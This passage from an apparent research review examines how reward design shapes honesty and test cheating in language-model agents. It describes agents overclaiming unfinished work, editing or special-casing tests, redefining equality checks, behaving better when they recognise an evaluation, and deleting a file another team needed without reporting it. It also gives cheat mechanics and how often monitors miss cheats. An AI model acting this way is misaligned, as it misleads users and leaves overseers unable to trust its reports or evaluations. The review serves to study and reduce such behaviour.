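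A model can't confess a mistake it doesn't recognize. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous. The agent that tested a plugin with stand-in software may have believed that the test proved enough, in which case its confession would repeat the error. If the judge can't detect a flaw either, the model loses no reward by leaving it out of the confession.

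The method also doesn't correct the answer the user reads. In some cases in the experiments, the model hid bad behavior in its answer and then admitted it in the confession. Developers can use these admissions to monitor the model or improve its training tasks, but users benefit only if someone passes on the admission or acts on it. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, with relatively little training.

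Confession training adjusts the same weights the model uses for its tasks, so it could in principle make the model worse at them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapter is off while the model works on a task, so training it can't change the model's ordinary behavior, which also means it can't make the original answer more honest.

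Yang and colleagues propose scoring the ordinary work report instead. They suggest testing the score on three reports about the same work, one overstated, one accurate, and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting. The cautious report matters because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by claiming nothing. One agent, for example, said it had updated seven places in a program when one of them still needed work. Withdrawing the whole claim would hide the updates it did make. The researchers haven't yet tried training with such a score.

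### Rewarding an agent for admitting a gap

Developers have also trained agents to admit in their main answer that they failed. OpenAI's *Codex system card* already listed false claims of completion among the coding agent's risks and gave safety training and user review as remedies. For GPT-5, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were far too large, some browsing tools returned errors, and some questions referred to a missing image.

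The company's 2025 system card compares the resulting model, gpt-5-thinking, with the older o3. The table shows how often each gave a deceptive response.

| Test | o3 (%) | gpt-5-thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87 | 9 |

The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. The tests also resemble the training tasks. But in a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's, which suggests the improvement extended beyond the tests.

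This training method doesn't seem to have stopped agents from misreporting tedious work they left unfinished. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after the method, yet they misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. One possible reason is that an agent can blame a broken tool for unfinished work, but has no such excuse when it skips 50 files it could have read. If so, developers need to reward honest reports on tasks that the agent could have finished.

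OpenAI has since changed its training again, from the pretraining data to the grading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of behavior, so the figure doesn't show whether overclaiming fell.

None of these experiments tests credit for disclosed partial completion, where the agent earns more for doing more of the task but only if it reports what is missing. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for the admission, not for how much of the task it completed. Ordinary partial credit rewards progress without requiring disclosure. For example, the reward in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a failed attempt credit for the tests its code passes, regardless of what the agent tells the user.

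The programming agent that has fixed four of five bugs would get a combined reward of 0.8 if it reports that the fifth remains, and 0 if it claims to have fixed all five or doesn't mention the fifth. No published study appears to have compared this reward with pass-fail. A fair test would train four copies of a model, one for each combination of pass-fail or partial credit, with or without a check on the report. It would measure both overclaiming and the number of tasks finished, because rewarding an agent for admitting gaps could also teach it to leave them.

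## Cheating on tests and the habits that carry over

Agents can deceive the verifier as well as the user. A coding agent that can't fix a bug may write code that passes the tests without fixing it, and under a pass-fail reward this earns as much as a real fix. Partial credit weakens the incentive to cheat when honest work passes most of the tests, but it also rewards each step of a cheat that the model can build one test at a time. Models that learned to cheat have gone on to misbehave in other ways. An OpenAI model also became more responsive to its grader's preferences as training continued. None of these experiments varied how finely the reward graded the work, so they don't show that this affects a model's values.

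### What a cheat earns

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have learned during training to exploit loopholes, its word for gaps between a test and the task it is meant to measure.

Suppose a task has ten tests, and one of them contradicts the instructions because someone typed the wrong expected value. A program that follows the instructions passes nine tests. To pass all ten, a program has to recognize the faulty test and return the wrong value. The table shows GRPO's advantages for a group of four attempts.

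| Attempt | Tests passed | Advantage, pass-fail | Advantage, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on the faulty test | 10 | 1.73 | 0.78 |
| Follows the instructions | 9 | −0.58 | 0.47 |
| Follows the instructions | 9 | −0.58 | 0.47 |
| Mostly broken | 2 | −0.58 | −1.72 |

Pass-fail scoring rewards only the program that cheats, so training makes the honest programs less likely, just like the broken one. Training on pass rate makes the honest programs more likely along with the cheating one.

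That protection disappears once the model is good at the task. If the fourth attempt also follows the instructions, the pass rates are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. GRPO's formula converts these to the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the cheat again gets 1.73 and every honest program gets −0.58. RLOO would preserve the size of the gap, giving the cheat an advantage of 0.1 with pass-rate rewards and 1 with pass-fail rewards.

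Partial credit does more harm when the model can build a cheat one piece at a time. If a task has ten tests worth 0.1 each and is too hard for the model, honest attempts may pass none of them. A program that stores the answer to one test scores 0.1, and each further stored answer adds another 0.1, so training can lead the model step by step to a program that stores all ten answers.

Under pass-fail, the model gets no reward for an incomplete cheat. If a cheat takes three actions, and the model tries each one independently in one attempt out of 20, all three occur together in one attempt out of 8,000. But with 768 attempts per training step, as in the tape-puzzle experiments, this cheat would appear about once every ten training steps, and pass-fail training could reinforce it just as it reinforced the first rare correct programs.

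Some cheats pass every test at once, with no intermediate steps. For example, a program can redefine "equal" so that any comparison with the expected answer succeeds. Partial credit gives the model no more help in finding such a cheat than a pass-fail reward does.

The worst tasks for a pass-fail reward are those no program can pass without cheating, because training can then reinforce only cheating. A designer can find many of these tasks by running a known correct solution against the tests, and can then remove any task where it fails.

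### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks on purpose in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often finished models cheat. They had a language model alter the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the original fix and the unchanged code against the altered tests and dropped any task that either one passed.

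The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a test that contradicted the task. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and the agents had more tools for them, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as counting calls to a function so that it could return different results for the same input.

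Small changes in the setup had large effects. The table gives cheating rates on the conflicting tasks, in percent.

| Change | Agent | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Strict instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Strict instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Several submissions with feedback, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33 | 38 |
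| A way to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| A way to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | o3 | 49 | 12 |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so a high cheating rate under those instructions could reflect the contradiction. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests.

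The last two rows are the most useful for a designer. An agent that had found the flaw had to keep submitting unless it had the option to stop, which let it end the attempt honestly, much as a model can say "I don't know" when that answer is allowed. The option only slightly reduced performance on the ordinary tasks, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the OpenAI models. A training reward could likewise give credit for correctly reporting a broken test, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test this because they did not train any models.

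Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored the scores and stopped the simplest cheat. Catching cheats afterward is less reliable. Language models that monitored the agents' records caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger projects. If those monitors determined rewards in training, at least a third of the cheats on the larger projects would still earn the reward.

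### Some models hardly learn to cheat

A model rewarded for cheating won't necessarily learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each loophole has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier lets the researchers compare the reward a program received with the reward it deserved. The loopholes range from inserting a certain string in a comment to altering the inputs the verifier uses to calculate the right answers.

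The research group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, varying the mixture of loopholes and the training settings, and allowing either single attempts or several attempts with feedback. Cheating increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for loopholes. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because it includes honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier missed.

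EleutherAI then trained models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of cheat and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for cheats, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When it didn't, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

That difference could mislead anyone comparing rewards. Researchers experimenting on Qwen might see no cheating on new problems with either pass-fail rewards or partial credit, but only because the habit rarely carries over in Qwen.

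### From cheating to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that cheating can lead to worse behavior. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat on the tests. It also began to sabotage code, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded directly. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behavior in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

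The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to disregard what people want only if the cheating was forbidden. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the technique a partial remedy and cites later work in which it still led to unwanted behavior.

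If that explanation is right, the instructions may matter more than the number of reward levels. A model that earns 0.9 for storing nine forbidden answers could learn to disregard instructions just as much as one that earns 1 for storing ten.

Training a model to imitate minor cheating can also lead to more serious cheating. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on low-harm examples of cheating became more likely to cheat on tasks where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. It adds that the models' awareness of being tested may have played a role.

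Cheating can spread without training when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When those who had seen an accepted cheat then got a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen one.

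Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. Developers who let agents share their attempts during training should remove detected cheats from the shared record, because a reward of 0 doesn't stop other agents from copying what they can see. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

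### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

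The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents written like ordinary web text. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then did the same task. The researchers used training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognize that it was being tested.

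They applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) from different points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
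|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is less surprising than the 9%, because the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents. Reading that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little. But when the checkpoint read that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise almost every time. Its reasoning often mentioned the grader.

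A second experiment makes it unlikely that the later checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better. It used harmless coding preferences, such as double quotes or a particular way of writing loops, on 14 coding evaluations. As o3's training continued, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader. However, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the evidence comes from a single training run.

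Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. So cheating on tests can come with a general sensitivity to what the grader rewards, at least in this family of models. Models from the same family also carried cheating over to new loopholes in EleutherAI's experiments.

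### A pursuit of reward or a set of reflexes

One common reading of such behavior is that the model works out what the grader rewards and looks for a way to get it, adapting as circumstances change. Another is that training leaves behind separate habits, such as special-casing a failing test or announcing success, which persist where they no longer earn reward. Greenblatt's experience with Claude fits the second reading better, since the agent kept overselling unfinished work even though this doesn't please a user who checks the work and has asked for full compliance. *why do models task game* raises a third possibility, that the model is trying to do what the user wants but getting it wrong.

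Whether cheating is a reflex or a way of pursuing reward affects what tests can show. A reflex should appear whenever a test resembles the situations that trained it, so developers can find it and train against it. A model that pursues reward will behave well in any test it recognizes if it predicts that good behavior will score well. It could have a low cheating rate on tests and still cheat where it predicts that nobody will check.

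The readings also imply different roles for partial credit. If models acquire reflexes, the reward matters for the particular actions it reinforced, and a model that learned to store answers under a pass-rate reward could keep that habit. If models learn to pursue reward in general, partial credit and pass-fail grading might teach the same behavior, since both reward attention to the grader. No experiment has yet separated these effects, but the distinction helps in deciding what to measure.

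Researchers can distinguish between these interpretations by changing what earns reward and checking whether the behavior changes to match. The late o3 checkpoint's behavior did, which is strong evidence that it was not just repeating fixed habits on the promise task. Results from finished models are more mixed.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the average tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

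The eight models seem to have cheated by reflex, since an agent that believed the warning and wanted to pass would not have cheated. But they may have expected to get away with it. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, and we would expect a model pursuing reward to change methods when its usual one becomes risky.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested how two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable responded to a hint that they were being evaluated. The models were placed in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt them into a shortcut, and some prompts included a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the sentence and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 dropped from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1 seems to take the shortcut by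 reflex and Fable 5.2 seems to respond to being evaluated, though Fable 5.2 might also have taken the sentence as a clue that its user cared about the rules. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice describes the work as tentative.

Apparent cheating can also be a misreading of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games and lost. A model determined to win by any means would have kept using the engine. Misunderstanding is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the engine, although a model that considered the engine part of its ability may have seen nothing to disclose.

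A better test would penalize a cheat the model knows from training and, at the same time, reward an unfamiliar action described only in documents. A model pursuing reward should drop the cheat and take the new action, while a model acting out of habit should keep cheating in the old way and ignore the new action. Using several kinds of task would show whether the same model pursues reward in some and acts out of habit in others, which is quite possible. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as depending on the situation, so a model might think about graders in agentic coding tasks and never in ordinary chats.

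### How often the newest models cheat

Earlier in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that models were increasingly cheating on tests.

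News stories in December said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less than their rivals. Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

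The table combines rates from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Some newer models also cheat less than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. The uncertainty is considerable (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but much too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

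The rates depend heavily on the test. On the benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, compared with 4.1% for both in Gray Swan's test. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of the table, used the chess engine in every game until Hoang defined the terms. An older test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates among 13 models ranging from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9%. A low rate therefore means a model rarely took the particular shortcuts in that test.

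A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the honeypot environments, but it exploited an unintended weakness in an ordinary programming benchmark. When it described some of its solutions, it also gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. According to peralice, it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and clearly improved only on a narrower kind of cheating. The same could be true of other models with low scores, though nobody has shown this for GPT-6.2 Astra.

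The figures also don't show which change in training reduced the cheating. Developers can fix faulty tests, add monitors, train on honest examples or change how they grade, and a ranking of finished models can't separate the effects of these changes.

### What a test of fineness would need

The work on abstention is the closest evidence on whether reward levels affect behavior outside training. Adding a third reward level for "I don't know" changed a habit that carried over to other tasks. But that level rewarded a particular behavior, so the result doesn't show what happens when a designer gives the same behavior more levels of reward.

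A direct experiment on cheating would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same flawed tests, rewarding some copies for the share of tests they pass and others only for passing them all. EleutherAI's problems would suit this because the secure verifier shows which rewards were undeserved, but the model should come from a family whose cheating carries over to new problems. The experiment would then measure behavior that neither reward covered, such as cheating on ImpossibleBench, overclaiming in file reviews and sensitivity to beliefs about the grader.

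Researchers would also have to control for the amount of cheating. If the copies of the model trained with pass-rate rewards cheated twice as often in training and later lied more, the extra practice at cheating could be the cause. Comparing checkpoints with equal cheating rates would show whether the kind of reward has a separate effect. Each kind of reward would need several training runs, because what a model learns in a single run can depend on chance.
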